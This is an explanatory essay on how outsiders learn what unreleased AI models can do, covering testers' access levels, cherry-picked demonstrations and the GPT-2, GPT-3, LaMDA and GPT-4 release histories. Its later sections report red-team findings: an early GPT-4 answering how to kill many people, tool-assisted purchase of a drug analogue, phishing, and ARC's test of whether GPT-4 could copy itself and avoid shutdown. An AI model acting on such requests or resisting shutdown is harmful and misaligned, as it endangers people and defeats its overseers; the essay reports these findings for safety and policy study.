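# Pre-release access, private demonstrations and the urgency of AI governance

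## How people learn what unreleased AI systems can do

AI companies use their newest models for weeks or months before the public can. During that time, they also give access to some outsiders, such as safety testers, government institutes, business customers and reporters. These people form views on how capable the technology has become and how soon it needs rules, and some publish or act on those views while almost nobody else can check them. The practice became publicly controversial in 2019, when OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT, withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 and released the model in stages over the year.

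A *frontier model* is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time. *Internal deployment* is the use of a model inside the company that built it, whether or not the company ever releases it. *Pre-release access* is the use of a model by chosen outsiders before the public can use it. *Staged release* means publishing a model in steps, by size or by group of users. *Restricted release* means announcing a model but offering it only to approved users. The *internal-public gap* is the difference, in time or in capability, between a company's best internal model and the best model the public can use. *Governance urgency* is how soon officials, experts or the public think rules are needed, as shown by what they say and how fast they act.

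### Who sees a model, and in what order

The people who train a model see it first. They have its weights (the numbers, adjusted in training, that make up the model), they know what data went into it, and they can run it as often as the company can afford. They also work with versions that outsiders rarely get. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request and are used by companies for research. Developers can also compare a striking result with all the runs in which the model failed, if someone counted those runs.

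Other staff are the next to learn what a model can do. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a study from the testing organisation Apollo Research, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) distinguish companies that open an internal model to everyone from those that limit it to selected teams or a few leaders. Engineers who use a model for their own work quickly find its faults on tasks they care about, while a chief executive who shares access with only five colleagues has far fewer people to contradict him. Even company-wide use is a poor substitute for measurement. Stix and colleagues worry that companies discover what their models can do mainly by using them and watching early users, and so notice many problems only after something has failed. They admit that there is little public evidence on internal practice and that much of their account is conjecture.

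Staff may also be describing more than a model. Kwon and Casper point out that an internal system can have permission to read the company's private code, run programs on its servers and start new training runs. An employee who reports that the new model did a week's work in an afternoon is describing what it did with those tools and permissions. A customer who later buys the same model without them may not see the same performance, even if the employee's report was accurate.

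Outside testers under contract come next. They include the non-profits METR and Apollo Research, and they look for dangerous capabilities such as hacking. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) divide what such testers receive into access to the model, information about it, and time.

Testers can have different levels of access to a model. With black-box access, a tester sends queries and reads the answers. Sometimes the tester can also read the chain of thought, the working text a model produces on its way to an answer, which helps to distinguish a refusal or a suspiciously weak performance from real inability. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internals, such as log-probabilities, which record how likely the model was to produce each possible next word. Because log-probabilities show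 how close a wrong answer came to being right, the tester gets a steadier estimate from the same number of queries. White-box access covers the whole model and lets the tester train it further to see whether a little extra training brings out a capability that ordinary queries missed. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds "outside-the-box" access, meaning access to source code, training data and the company's own test results. According to the same study, outsiders often get only black-box access, and the developer decides which level they get.

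Testers also have little time. Testing periods before release range from none to more than twenty working days. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute each had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025. A few days are enough to run existing tests, but rarely enough to design new ones, repair the ones that break and run everything again. This matters most for negative results. When a hurried tester reports that a model failed to do something dangerous, the model may lack the ability, or the tester may not have found the right instructions and tools in time. Hurried testers can also err in the other direction, by overstating a surprising result they had no time to repeat.

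Companies have reasons to limit testers' access. A tester with log-probabilities can work out details of a model's size and design that would be useful to a competitor, and one who knows how the safety filters work can get round them. Supervising testers also takes up staff time just before a launch. Charnock and colleagues think that controlled interfaces, confidentiality agreements and methods from other audited industries can handle most of these problems. They want access to increase with the stakes, from black-box for a minor update to grey-box for a marked jump in capability and white-box when the decision to release depends on the result. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls only for "appropriate" access, without specifying what that means in practice.

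*Frontier AI Auditing* cites tests by two government institutes, the AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, as examples of deeper access than usual. Both tested unreleased models from Anthropic and OpenAI. An institute that has tested both companies' models can compare them on the same tasks, which neither company can do with a rival's unreleased model. Deeper access can still be brief, as it was in the week of testing with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

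Customers chosen for early access can test a model on their own work, so the company doesn't pick the task and the customer knows what a good result looks like. But these customers usually don't know whether the model does equally well on other tasks, and they have some interest in being invited to the next preview. Journalists at a private demonstration see only what the presenter runs. If they are given a login and enough time, they can try their own questions, though seldom enough of them to tell how often the model succeeds.

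The public is the last group to get access to a model, and the largest. Once a company releases a model, regulators learn about it from users, researchers, newspapers and competitors, whether or not the company cooperates. Kwon and Casper observe that an internal model produces no such signals. But the public can test only the released product. Its guardrails can hide the upper limit of what the model can do, and usage limits may keep independent researchers from running enough trials for a reliable figure. A release can therefore settle whether the product is as good as the company claimed without settling whether an internal version did what an employee said it did.

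Companies usually follow this order but sometimes depart from it. Government partners and participants in early-access schemes may see a model while most of the company's own staff cannot. The whole sequence took about six months for GPT-4.

### Showing and measuring

In a *demonstration*, the presenter chooses the task and the result to show. An *evaluation* measures the model's performance on tasks the tester fixed in advance, and counts its failures. The same model can undergo both on the same day, and spectators tend to remember the demonstration.

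In the early 1980s, Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board moved spent nuclear fuel by rail in heavy steel containers called flasks, and the public did not like it. In July 1984 the board crashed a diesel train into one of the flasks at a hundred miles per hour, and millions watched on television, either live or on the evening news. The locomotive weighed 140 tons and pulled three passenger cars, yet the flask, pressurised to 100 pounds per square inch, lost only 0.29 pounds per square inch, according to ANS Nuclear Cafe's *A look back at 1984 U.K. spent fuel flask test* (2020). The board's chairman, Sir Walter Marshall, said on camera that anyone the crash did not convince would not be convinced by anything. Collins and Pinch (2002) recount the scene in *Crash!* and mention that their details come from *Operation Smash Hit*, a film made by the board's own information department.

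The viewers had good evidence that one flask survived one collision. Marshall made a much broader claim, that the flasks were safe. To conclude this from the crash, a viewer would have to know whether a head-on collision at that speed is the most severe accident a flask could have on a railway, whether this flask was like the others in service, and what a long fire would do. Viewers could see none of this on the screen. In *The Golem at Large*, the book that contains the chapter, Collins and Pinch write that the conclusions people drew from the crash were "less clear than they appeared".

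The board's engineers had other grounds for confidence. The crash ended a project of about four years, in which they ran more than a hundred tests on components, scale models and other test pieces, and finally dropped a full-sized flask. So Marshall may well have been right, for reasons his audience never saw. Spectators at a demonstration cannot tell whether the presenter has many careful measurements or none, because the crash looks the same either way.

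A language model given the same request twice will often produce one good answer and one bad one, so whoever prepares a demonstration can ask ten times and show the best answer. The flask crash did not have this difficulty, because it went out live and the board could not choose the best of several takes.

### The best of ten tries

The effect of this choice is easy to calculate. Suppose a model succeeds at a task with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent. It fails every one of k tries with probability (1 − p)^k. The presenter therefore has at least one success to show with probability

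1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model succeeds at a task with probability p = 0.3, the chance of at least one success in ten independent tries is 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97%. A presenter who shows only the best of the ten will therefore almost always have a successful demonstration, even though the model fails at the task seven times out of ten.

A viewer might know that a model is either weak, succeeding 30% of the time, or strong, succeeding 90% of the time, and think the two equally likely. If she watches one unselected try and it succeeds, she should compare how probable that success was under each possibility. The chance that the model is strong becomes 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3), or 75%. If the presenter instead shows the best of ten tries, a strong model would almost certainly have produced a success, and a weak one would have done so with probability 0.97. Her new estimate is then 1 / (1 + 0.97), or about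 51%, barely above the 50% she started with.

| Tries behind the one success shown | Weak model (30%) yields a success | Strong model (90%) yields a success | Viewer's probability that the model is the strong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 90% | 75% |
| 2 | 51% | 99% | 66% |
| 3 | 66% | 99.9% | 60% |
| 5 | 83% | over 99.9% | 55% |
| 10 | 97% | over 99.9% | 51% |

The first few discarded attempts account for most of the drop in how confident the viewer should be. Two are enough to lower her confidence from 75% to 60%. In practice, she does not know how many attempts the presenter made. If she thinks one and ten are equally likely, her confidence should also be about 60%. The common mistake is to treat every demonstration as a single honest attempt and remain 75% confident.

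The same ten tries would have been very informative if someone had counted the successes. Nine successes out of ten favour the strong model by odds of about 2,800 to 1, and three out of ten favour the weak one by about 30,000 to 1. Showing only the best run discards that information. This is one argument for giving outsiders stable access to a model so that they can repeat the runs themselves. Charnock and colleagues point out that developers then cannot pick out their best runs for publication.

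Repeated tries on one task help the presenter less than the table indicates, because they are seldom independent. A model that misunderstands a problem once tends to misunderstand it again. But a presenter who can also search through fifty tasks for one that the model handles well gains a second layer of selection, which the viewer cannot see either.

Demonstrations can still be good evidence when earlier systems could hardly have done the task. If the weak model in the example succeeded only once in a thousand tries, it would produce a success within ten tries only about 1% of the time. A viewer who saw a success should then be 99% sure that she was looking at the strong model, even if the success was selected from ten tries. Sometimes the best of ten tries is the right thing to measure. If an attacker can run the mediocre model ten times and recognise the attempt that worked, its 97% chance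 of at least one success is a fair measure of how useful it is to him. An office that wants a model to process invoices unattended also has to care about the seven tries in ten that fail.

### Certainty and distance

People who have seen an unreleased model also differ in how sure they are. In *The Certainty Trough*, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie (1998) calls it an oversimplification to expect the people closest to a technology to have the most confidence in it and people who know nothing of it to be afraid. His earlier study of nuclear missile guidance systems, *Inventing Accuracy* (MacKenzie, 1990), drew on 140 interviews with military officers, senior defence officials and the technologists who built the systems.

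The pattern is a curve of doubt plotted against distance from the people who produce the knowledge. Those people are fairly doubtful themselves, because they remember the awkward measurements and the assumptions behind each figure. Doubt falls to a trough among people who are committed to the technology but receive the figures ready-made. It rises again among people further away, who feel alienated from the technology or have staked their careers on a rival.

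Harry Collins, co-author of the train-crash study, sums up the first part of the curve in Physics Today's *Questions and answers with Harry Collins* (2015), saying that in science, as in love, "distance lends enchantment". He says research looks more decisively perfect, or more decisively wrong, from further away, so outsiders can be more certain than insiders.

Applied to unreleased AI, the certainty trough predicts that the staff who run the evaluations will hedge, and that the firmest statements will come from people one step removed, such as executives, investors, delighted early customers and commentators who have just watched a demonstration. Researchers committed to a different approach to AI should be the hardest to impress. The pattern describes how sure people are, not who is right. It applies to alarm as well as enthusiasm, since a person can fully accept a company's claims about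 its model and be terrified by them.

MacKenzie's certainty trough is difficult to apply to AI companies because the person who makes the measurements often also owns shares, believes in the mission and speaks to the press, which places her at two points on the curve at once. If an engineer is very confident, a defender of the trough can always say that her commitment outweighed her closeness to the work, so no level of confidence would contradict the theory. The curve is also a schematic summary of several pieces of research and has no scale, so it can't show how much an engineer's doubt should exceed an investor's. It is more useful as a prompt to ask any witness what she measured herself and what a colleague told her.

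### Early ignorance and late control

Officials face a problem of timing as well as one of evidence. David Collingridge, a scholar of technology policy who worked from the late 1970s to the early 1990s, set out two conditions for avoiding a technology's harms. Somebody must know that the technology has or will have harmful effects, and it must be possible to change it to avoid them. These conditions tend to hold at different times, which is known as the Collingridge dilemma. Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012) quotes his formulation, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is plain, change has become costly and slow.

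Technologies become hard to change because people and institutions arrange their affairs around them, and those who benefit will defend them. The law-review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes how these constituencies obstruct effective control just as experience makes clear which controls would be desirable. The article also calls the dilemma a crisp theoretical proposition about a complex reality, which is a good reason not to treat it as a law of nature.

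For AI models, the dilemma predicts that governments will hesitate to regulate before release because they lack evidence, and will find afterwards that millions of users and many businesses depend on what they meant to regulate. But Demos Helsinki, a Finnish think tank, notes that in the early stages the consequences of a technology may be poorly known or may be known "only by those closely involved in development work". In the second case the facts exist but officials lack them, and a law requiring companies to show their models to a government institute before release would give officials those facts while change is still easy.

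Pre-release testing would provide only part of the early knowledge Collingridge had in mind, because he was concerned with social consequences and testers mostly measure capabilities. An institute can establish in a week that a model finds flaws in software, but not who will use it for that, how quickly defenders will adapt, or what untested uses several million people will find for it. An insider who has watched a model for six months knows a great deal about it but, like everyone else, is often guessing about its effects on society.

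Internal deployment also brings the late stage forward, because a company that has rebuilt its research around an unreleased model depends on it before any official has had a chance to act while change is easy. Kwon and Casper describe internal use as upstream of release, since companies use internal models to build the next ones. Stix and colleagues argue that time to make policy may be running out, because companies have incentives to keep their best systems in-house. Their argument relies on forecasts of how soon very advanced AI will arrive, made by company leaders who have privileged access and a large stake. The trough is a reason to discount confident claims from people committed to the technology, but the dilemma is a reason not to wait until those claims are proven.

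### Questions to ask of each episode

Between 2019 and 2026 the same situation recurred many times with different models, and the cases can be compared by asking four questions about each. The first is who saw the model, whether its developers, other staff, testers, officials, customers or reporters. The second is what they saw, because a selected result, an hour of open-ended use and an evaluation with counted results are different kinds of evidence, even when witnesses describe them in the same excited words. The third is what outsiders could check, both at the time and after release. The fourth is what the people with access then said, and whether they were talking about that model or one they expected to follow.

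The remaining questions are what governments did, as opposed to announced, and how many days after a demonstration they did it. A speech takes less commitment than a testing agreement, and an agreement takes less than a law. The number of days is a rough measure of governance urgency, but it can mislead, because an official who signs an order a week after a demonstration may have had the draft ready for a year.

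## 2019 to 2022: GPT-2, GPT-3 and LaMDA before the public could use them

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The model predicts the next word of a text, adds it and predicts again, so it can continue any opening for a page or more. OpenAI had trained it on eight million web pages, found through links that Reddit users had voted up. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, or weights, more than ten times as many as its predecessor, GPT. In the best-known sample, GPT-2 wrote a news report about English-speaking unicorns. In *OpenAI's GPT-2*, the dialogue researcher Ryan Lowe said the sample shocked him, and recalled searching his own system's output in late 2016 for a single plausible sentence.

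### What OpenAI showed and what it kept back

The GPT-2 announcement included both test results and samples of the model's writing. On LAMBADA, a test in which a model has to supply the last word of a long passage, GPT-2 got 63% right, against a previous record of 59% and a human score above 95%. Someone who read only these figures would have seen a good advance with a long way still to go. The samples, which OpenAI had picked by hand, made a stronger impression. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) reported that about 50% of samples were "reasonable" on popular subjects such as Brexit, and fewer on technical ones. The model sometimes described fires burning under water.

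At a 50% success rate, five tries produce at least one good sample 97% of the time. Lowe credits OpenAI with stating how many tries each displayed sample took and publishing hundreds of unselected samples, which gave readers some help in correcting for selection. He also wanted to know how many different prompts the company had tried.

OpenAI released only the smallest version of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters (it first gave the figure as 117 million). It withheld the larger models, the training data and the training code because it feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others, and automate abuse, spam and phishing. The company called this an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It expected that some other groups could reproduce the model, and hoped to gain time for a discussion before many did.

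Reporters heard about GPT-2 before most researchers. OpenAI emailed selected journalists under an embargo, according to The Next Web, and some outlets also got limited access to a demonstration version, according to Fortune (2025). Matt Gardner, a researcher in natural language processing, complained that journalists had seen the large model and no researcher he knew of had. The reporters could show that the samples were not a fluke. Researchers were better placed to judge how far GPT-2 was ahead of other models, but they had only a paper and a much smaller version of the model.

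### The publicity objection

Many researchers concluded that OpenAI wanted attention. Anima Anandkumar, a prominent machine-learning researcher, accused the company of using "too dangerous to release" as clickbait. Zachary Lipton, another machine-learning researcher, made the case at length in a blog post that Zeus News reproduced. He thought GPT-2 was good but ordinary work that any of dozens of laboratories might have produced within a month or two. If so, withholding OpenAI's model would protect nobody. He also noticed that the big news stories had appeared at the same time as OpenAI's own post, and thought the company had probably arranged this.

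Lipton didn't think publicity was the whole explanation. He found it plausible that OpenAI's staff had read the fake articles and become worried. He had considered machine-written text a risk since 2015, when he trained a model to fabricate product reviews. The Next Web made a version of the objection that didn't assume a bad motive. About half of OpenAI's email was about GPT-2, and the other half was about the ethics of releasing AI models in general. Headline writers merged the two, and readers believed OpenAI knew the model was dangerous, when the company had said only that it couldn't be sure the model was safe.

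Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, replied to Anandkumar that the company was worried about impersonation and fabricated news. Elsewhere he said that OpenAI wanted to discuss who should assess, and how, a risk that people can discover only by testing a model. These statements answer the charge about motive, but not Lipton's point that withholding the model would achieve nothing.

Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, answered that point in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) by estimating the cost of copying the model. He wrote that anyone could rent 80 graphics processors for a month and train a copy for about $50,000, or perhaps twice that after some trial and error, so withholding the model would gain a couple of months. He thought that delay was worth something, since computer-security researchers who find a flaw also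 warn the people affected before they publish it. But he noted that a foreign power that wanted to disrupt an election could easily find $100,000, while many of the people who might build defences could not. Howard said he did not know whether OpenAI should release the model.

Lowe, who had been an intern at OpenAI in 2017, was more confident that GPT-2 deserved the coverage. He agreed that it contained no new algorithm, but argued that the hard part of technology is usually showing that something can be done, and said that every layperson he had spoken to was stunned. He added that researchers can underestimate what their work will do outside the laboratory, because from the inside progress feels incremental and nothing works as it should. He admitted that outsiders had to take OpenAI at its word about its motives, which he found easy because he knew many of the people there.

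Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, defended OpenAI's decision to withhold the full model in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*. He expected a copy to appear within months whatever OpenAI did. But he thought withholding the model was useful practice on a fairly harmless system before a dangerous one arrived, and that it drew attention, without which laws would not come. On this view, evidence that OpenAI sought publicity would not count against the decision.

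In August, MIT Technology Review (2019) reported that researchers were still divided between those who saw a smart precaution and those who saw a stunt. Outsiders could not determine the motive, and a company can want publicity for a real hazard. Critics raised the objection about publicity again over Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. Lipton's claim that copies would soon appear was easier to check, and it was tested over the next nine months.

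### Nine months of partial release

In May 2019 OpenAI adopted staged release as a policy and began sharing the two biggest versions with chosen partners.

| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | none given |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| 20 August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

OpenAI also published about 250,000 samples for each model and setting, including the two sizes it was still withholding. Outsiders could count failures in the full model's output, but they could not give it their own prompts.

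The credibility scores come from Cornell University, one of four research partners. In *All the News that's Fit to Fabricate*, Kreps, McCain and Brundage (2020) tested whether readers believed machine-written news. The paper's appendix describes the first stage, on 24 July 2019. The team recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, and assigned 125 to each version of a story about North Korea. One version was the original New York Times article, and GPT-2 had written the others from short prompts. In results that OpenAI cited in August, 72% of one group judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for the genuine ones.

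If those groups also had about 125 people each, the eleven-point gap has a margin of error of roughly ten points either way. A person had also chosen among GPT-2's outputs, to imitate how a propaganda office would work, so the 72% measures what a human editor can do with the model and is too high for the model alone.

OpenAI said in August that such results made it more cautious. In November it cited the scores for each model size as a reason to release the largest version. The step from 355 to 774 million parameters had raised the score by 0.65, while the next doubling raised it by only 0.19. Comparing a new model with the last one published is a sensible way to estimate the extra harm from one more release, but a developer who always does this can let small increases add up to a large risk without ever asking whether the total is acceptable.

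In the full Cornell study, readers largely could not tell machine text from human text, but reading the machine text did little to change their views on policy. The second finding weakens the case for alarm, since a propagandist needs readers to change their minds as well as believe the story. Sarah Kreps and colleagues disclosed that OpenAI had provided the early access under a non-disclosure agreement and that Brundage worked at OpenAI. Kreps paid for the research from her own funds. In a later essay for the Brookings Institution, Kreps and McCain welcomed the delayed release.

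The Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism and extremism fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist material, and generated synthetic propaganda for all four ideologies. This showed that an extremist group could do the same, but not that any group would try. The University of Oregon worked on tests for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied how well statistical methods could detect the output of fine-tuned models.

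OpenAI built its own detector, which recognised about 95% of the largest model's text. If it also classified 95% of human text correctly, then in a set of 10,000 articles with 100 written by machine, it would catch 95 of the 100 and wrongly flag 495 human-written ones. More than four in five of its flags would be false. At 99.9% accuracy, it would catch nearly all the machine-written articles and wrongly flag about ten others. OpenAI thought a working system would need 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy, and warned that detection would become harder as models grew.

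OpenAI also looked for misuse, and in November it reported finding some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no actual cases and no code written for the purpose. It acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. OpenAI also learned little from the search about the largest model, because the public had been able to use only the smaller ones.

By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five other groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models, also limited what it released, as did the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington with their own news-writing model, Grover. Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, announced a copy of the full model in June and then decided not to publish it. *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, a discussion of his decision, describes the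 charge that OpenAI had staged a publicity stunt as the response that news and Twitter had selected for.

Toby Shevlane's doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, which draws on 42 interviews with AI researchers, describes staged release as dependent on this coordination. Withholding a model works only while everyone else who could publish one also holds back. That ended on 22 August 2019, when Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent graduates of Brown University, published a model of the same size as the one OpenAI was withholding. They put the computing cost at about $50,000, as Howard had. Lipton was right that others could do it, but the public copy took six months instead of one or two, partly because several people who could have published chose to wait. Staged release can also fail much faster. When Stability AI tried a similar approach with its image generator Stable Diffusion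 in 2022, the weights leaked within 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

### Which fears came true

Nobody has documented serious harm from GPT-2. According to Simon Willison's *GPT-2 five years later* (2024), anyone could by then train a comparable model for around $20. Much larger models were also free to download. If text of that quality could overwhelm public debate, it would have done so.

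Automated propaganda did appear later, produced with better models, but it had less effect than people had predicted. In May 2024 OpenAI announced that it had stopped five covert influence operations from using its models, and that the operations did not seem to have gained a meaningfully larger audience by using them. The warning about detection has proved more accurate. OpenAI launched a new detector in January 2023 and withdrew it that July because it was too inaccurate. The company's technical forecast that performance would keep rising with more data and computing power was the most accurate.

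The people with early access were therefore right about where the technology was heading but misjudged the danger of GPT-2 itself. In a 2024 passage that Willison quotes, Clark compared the decision to trading, where someone can be right about what will happen and still have little chance of getting the timing right. People who worked on the release also disagree about how to describe it. Fortune reported that in March 2025 Miles Brundage, who had left OpenAI, accused the company of rewriting its history. OpenAI had presented the GPT-2 release as outsized caution, while Brundage saw it as an early example of the step-by-step releases that the company now favours.

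### GPT-3 and the screenshots

In June 2020 OpenAI opened GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, to selected users in a private beta. This time it kept the weights on its own servers, so it could monitor use and revoke access. Everyone else saw only what those users chose to post. In July a developer named Sharif Shameem shared a video of GPT-3 turning a plain-English description into the code for a web page, and similar clips spread widely, usually without a count of failed attempts.

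Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded that "the GPT-3 hype is way too much" and that the model still made silly mistakes. Under MacKenzie's certainty trough, an executive should be more confident than a stranger, but here the strangers were more confident than Altman. They had seen the model's best outputs, while Altman had presumably seen many of the weaker ones.

In September the Guardian published an opinion article under GPT-3's name. The newspaper's editors explained that they had combined the best parts of eight essays, though many readers probably remembered only the headline about a robot author. Sceptics had trouble testing the model themselves. Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, who doubted that it understood what it wrote, said that OpenAI had put off their requests for access. A colleague who had access ran their questions for them, and they published the model's successes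 along with its errors.

Selected outputs can also fail to show some of a model's abilities. In a March 2023 note that Willison collected, Clark wrote that neither OpenAI nor its partners knew everything GPT-4 could do when it was released, and that the same had been true of GPT-3. A few hundred early users try only what they think of. OpenAI dropped the waiting list for GPT-3 in November 2021, about seventeen months after the beta began.

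### LaMDA and the claim of sentience

In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, told the Washington Post that the company's conversational model LaMDA was sentient. His job had been to check whether it produced discriminatory or hateful language, and he had talked with it for months. He published a long conversation in which LaMDA said it was a person and was afraid of being turned off. Google replied that its ethicists and technical staff had reviewed his concerns and found the evidence did not support them. It put him on leave and dismissed him in July.

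The public could read the transcript but could not talk to the model. Lemoine and a collaborator had assembled it from several sessions and edited their own questions, but said they had not edited LaMDA's answers. They had also asked leading questions, and a language model tends to continue in whatever direction its user sets. OpenAI had called GPT-2 "chameleon-like" for this reason in 2019. When the Post's reporter asked LaMDA whether it thought of itself as a person, it said no. Lemoine said she had got a robot's answer because she had treated LaMDA like a robot.

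That exchange is the most useful evidence in the episode because it shows that the answer depended on who asked and how. Outsiders with access could have repeated it many times and asked LaMDA to argue with equal feeling that it was a squirrel. Such tests would have shown that its statements about itself were weak evidence, but they could not have proved that it had no experiences, because scientists have no agreed test for that. In August, Google let small groups of the public try LaMDA in an app but limited them to a few set exercises, so they had no good way to examine Lemoine's claim.

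Lemoine was an insider who had used LaMDA directly for months, but colleagues with at least as much access thought he was wrong. Months of talking to an unreleased model did not make his judgement reliable, because conversation alone could not show whether a fluent answer came from feeling or from training on what people write about their feelings.

### Publication norms and little else

The GPT-2 affair mainly led researchers to debate how to publish their work. OpenAI began a project on the subject with the Partnership on AI, an association of companies and non-profits. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, required authors to add a statement on the broader impact of their work. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral board decide who gets early access during a staged release, because testers might otherwise keep quiet about unflattering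 results for fear of losing their access.

Governments did much less. OpenAI testified to the US Congress in June 2019, about four months after announcing GPT-2, at a hearing on synthetic media that touched on machine-written text. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in 2021, but Shevlane points out that it covered how companies use AI in their services and did not regulate the sharing of research. No government in these years required a company to show it a language model before release.

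When it announced GPT-2, OpenAI had also asked governments to measure the capabilities of AI systems and track their effects on society. Officials could have done that without deciding whether GPT-2 was dangerous. By the time of his 2024 retrospective, excerpted in *GPT2, Five Years On*, Clark had come to prefer such policies, which make sense in any future, to those that rest on a confident forecast of one risk. He added that governments seldom give back the powers they acquire. No government set up an institute to test the most advanced models until 2023.

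## 2022 to 2023: GPT-4 in private and the first wave of political attention

ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5 when OpenAI released it on 30 November 2022, but the company already had a better model, GPT-4. The *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety document published with that model, states that GPT-4 finished training in August 2022. The public could not use it by name until about seven months later.

| Date | GPT-4 | What the public could use |
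|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | Training ends, and OpenAI starts recruiting outside testers | GPT-3 and its variants |
| September 2022 | Bill Gates watches it take a biology exam | GPT-3 and its variants |
| 30 November 2022 | Testing continues | ChatGPT, running on GPT-3.5 |
| January 2023 | Sam Altman previews it to members of Congress | ChatGPT |
| 7 February 2023 | Microsoft uses it in its Bing chatbot without saying so | The Bing chatbot, through a waiting list |
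| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI releases it | GPT-4, for paying ChatGPT users |

"Finished training" is imprecise because OpenAI trains its models in two stages. It first trains a model to predict the next word, then adjusts it so that people prefer its answers. For GPT-4, the second stage continued until shortly before release, so people who saw it in different months saw different models. OpenAI distinguishes GPT-4-early, which had few safeguards, from GPT-4-launch, which its staff put through a final round of internal adversarial testing on 10 March.

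OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) omits the model's size, training data, training method and the computing power used to train it, citing competition and safety. OpenAI had published the number of parameters for GPT-2 and GPT-3.

OpenAI says it spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements before launching GPT-4, partly because it feared setting off a race. It also hired forecasters with good track records to predict how different launch plans would affect that race. They predicted that waiting another six months and publicizing the launch less would slow it down. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 without the extra delay, and did not explain in the system card how much weight it gave the forecasts.

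### Bill Gates and the biology exam

In *The Age of AI has Begun* (2023), Bill Gates recalls challenging OpenAI in mid-2022 to train a model that could pass the Advanced Placement biology exam, which American high-school students take for college credit. The model had to answer questions it hadn't been specifically trained to answer. He thought this would take two or three years. In September he watched the model get 59 of 60 multiple-choice questions right and write answers to six open ones. An outside expert gave it a 5, the highest mark.

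This was a good test by the standards of private demonstrations, because Gates had picked the exam, everyone in the room could count the mistakes, and someone from outside did the marking. If the sixty questions were a fair sample, the model's true success rate on such questions was probably above 90%. But Gates had no way to check whether the same questions, or similar ones, had been in the training data. The exam was also easier for language models than he supposed, since GPT-3.5 got a 4, a comfortable pass, in OpenAI's published results.

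Somebody then asked the model what to say to a father with a sick child, and Gates thought its reply was better than most people in the room would have given. He called the experience stunning and compared it with seeing his first graphical user interface in 1980. He then predicted large changes in medicine, schooling and office work. The exam result was evidence that the model could answer difficult biology questions, but it fell far short of showing that the model could handle a clinic's paperwork or teach a child.

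Gates was impressed but not alarmed. He wrote that the danger of AI running out of control was "no more urgent today" than before the recent advances, and that none of them had brought AI much closer to setting its own goals. He also expected developers to fix most invented facts and arithmetic errors in less than two years. He was about half right. By September 2024 OpenAI had a model, o1, that was far better than GPT-4 at competition mathematics, but a year later its researchers were still publishing work on why models make things up.

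Gates published his essay a week after GPT-4's release, so readers could try the model themselves. He had co-founded Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, which readers had reason to keep in mind.

### What the outside testers found

OpenAI asked more than fifty experts to look for dangerous or unwanted behaviour in GPT-4, a practice known as red teaming. Their fields included chemistry, cybersecurity, law, education and nuclear risk. The company admits that most had ties to English-speaking Western countries, and that the way it chose them favoured risks that academics and AI firms already worried about.

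These testers saw behavior that Gates did not describe and that later users rarely encountered. In The Cognitive Revolution's *OpenAI's GPT-4 Discussion with Red Teamer Nathan Labenz and Erik Torenberg*, Labenz called the early version "totally amoral". It answered him when he asked how to kill as many people as possible. OpenAI's system card includes a similar question, about how to kill the most people with one dollar, to show how the early version differed from the released version.

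Other results were more mixed. A tester connected GPT-4 to a literature search, a molecule database and a purchasing check, and asked for a compound similar to a leukaemia drug. GPT-4 used these tools to find alternatives that were on sale. When the tester tried to buy one, the supplier insisted on a university or laboratory address, but the package arrived at the tester's home. OpenAI could not tell whether the supplier had recognised the tester as a university researcher or had made a mistake. Testers also found that GPT-4 wrote convincing phishing emails when given background on the target, but was poor at finding targets itself.

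The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit whose testing team later became METR, ran the most ambitious test. It put GPT-4 in a loop that let the model run code, reason in writing and hand work to copies of itself. ARC wanted to know whether the program, given a little money and a cloud server, could make more money, copy itself and avoid being shut down. ARC found the versions it tested ineffective at these tasks.

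But ARC's reassuring finding came from testing an earlier version of GPT-4. The version OpenAI released could handle longer texts and solved some problems better. ARC also could not train the model further for the task. OpenAI acknowledged that ARC would need to test the final version with that further training to judge it reliably.

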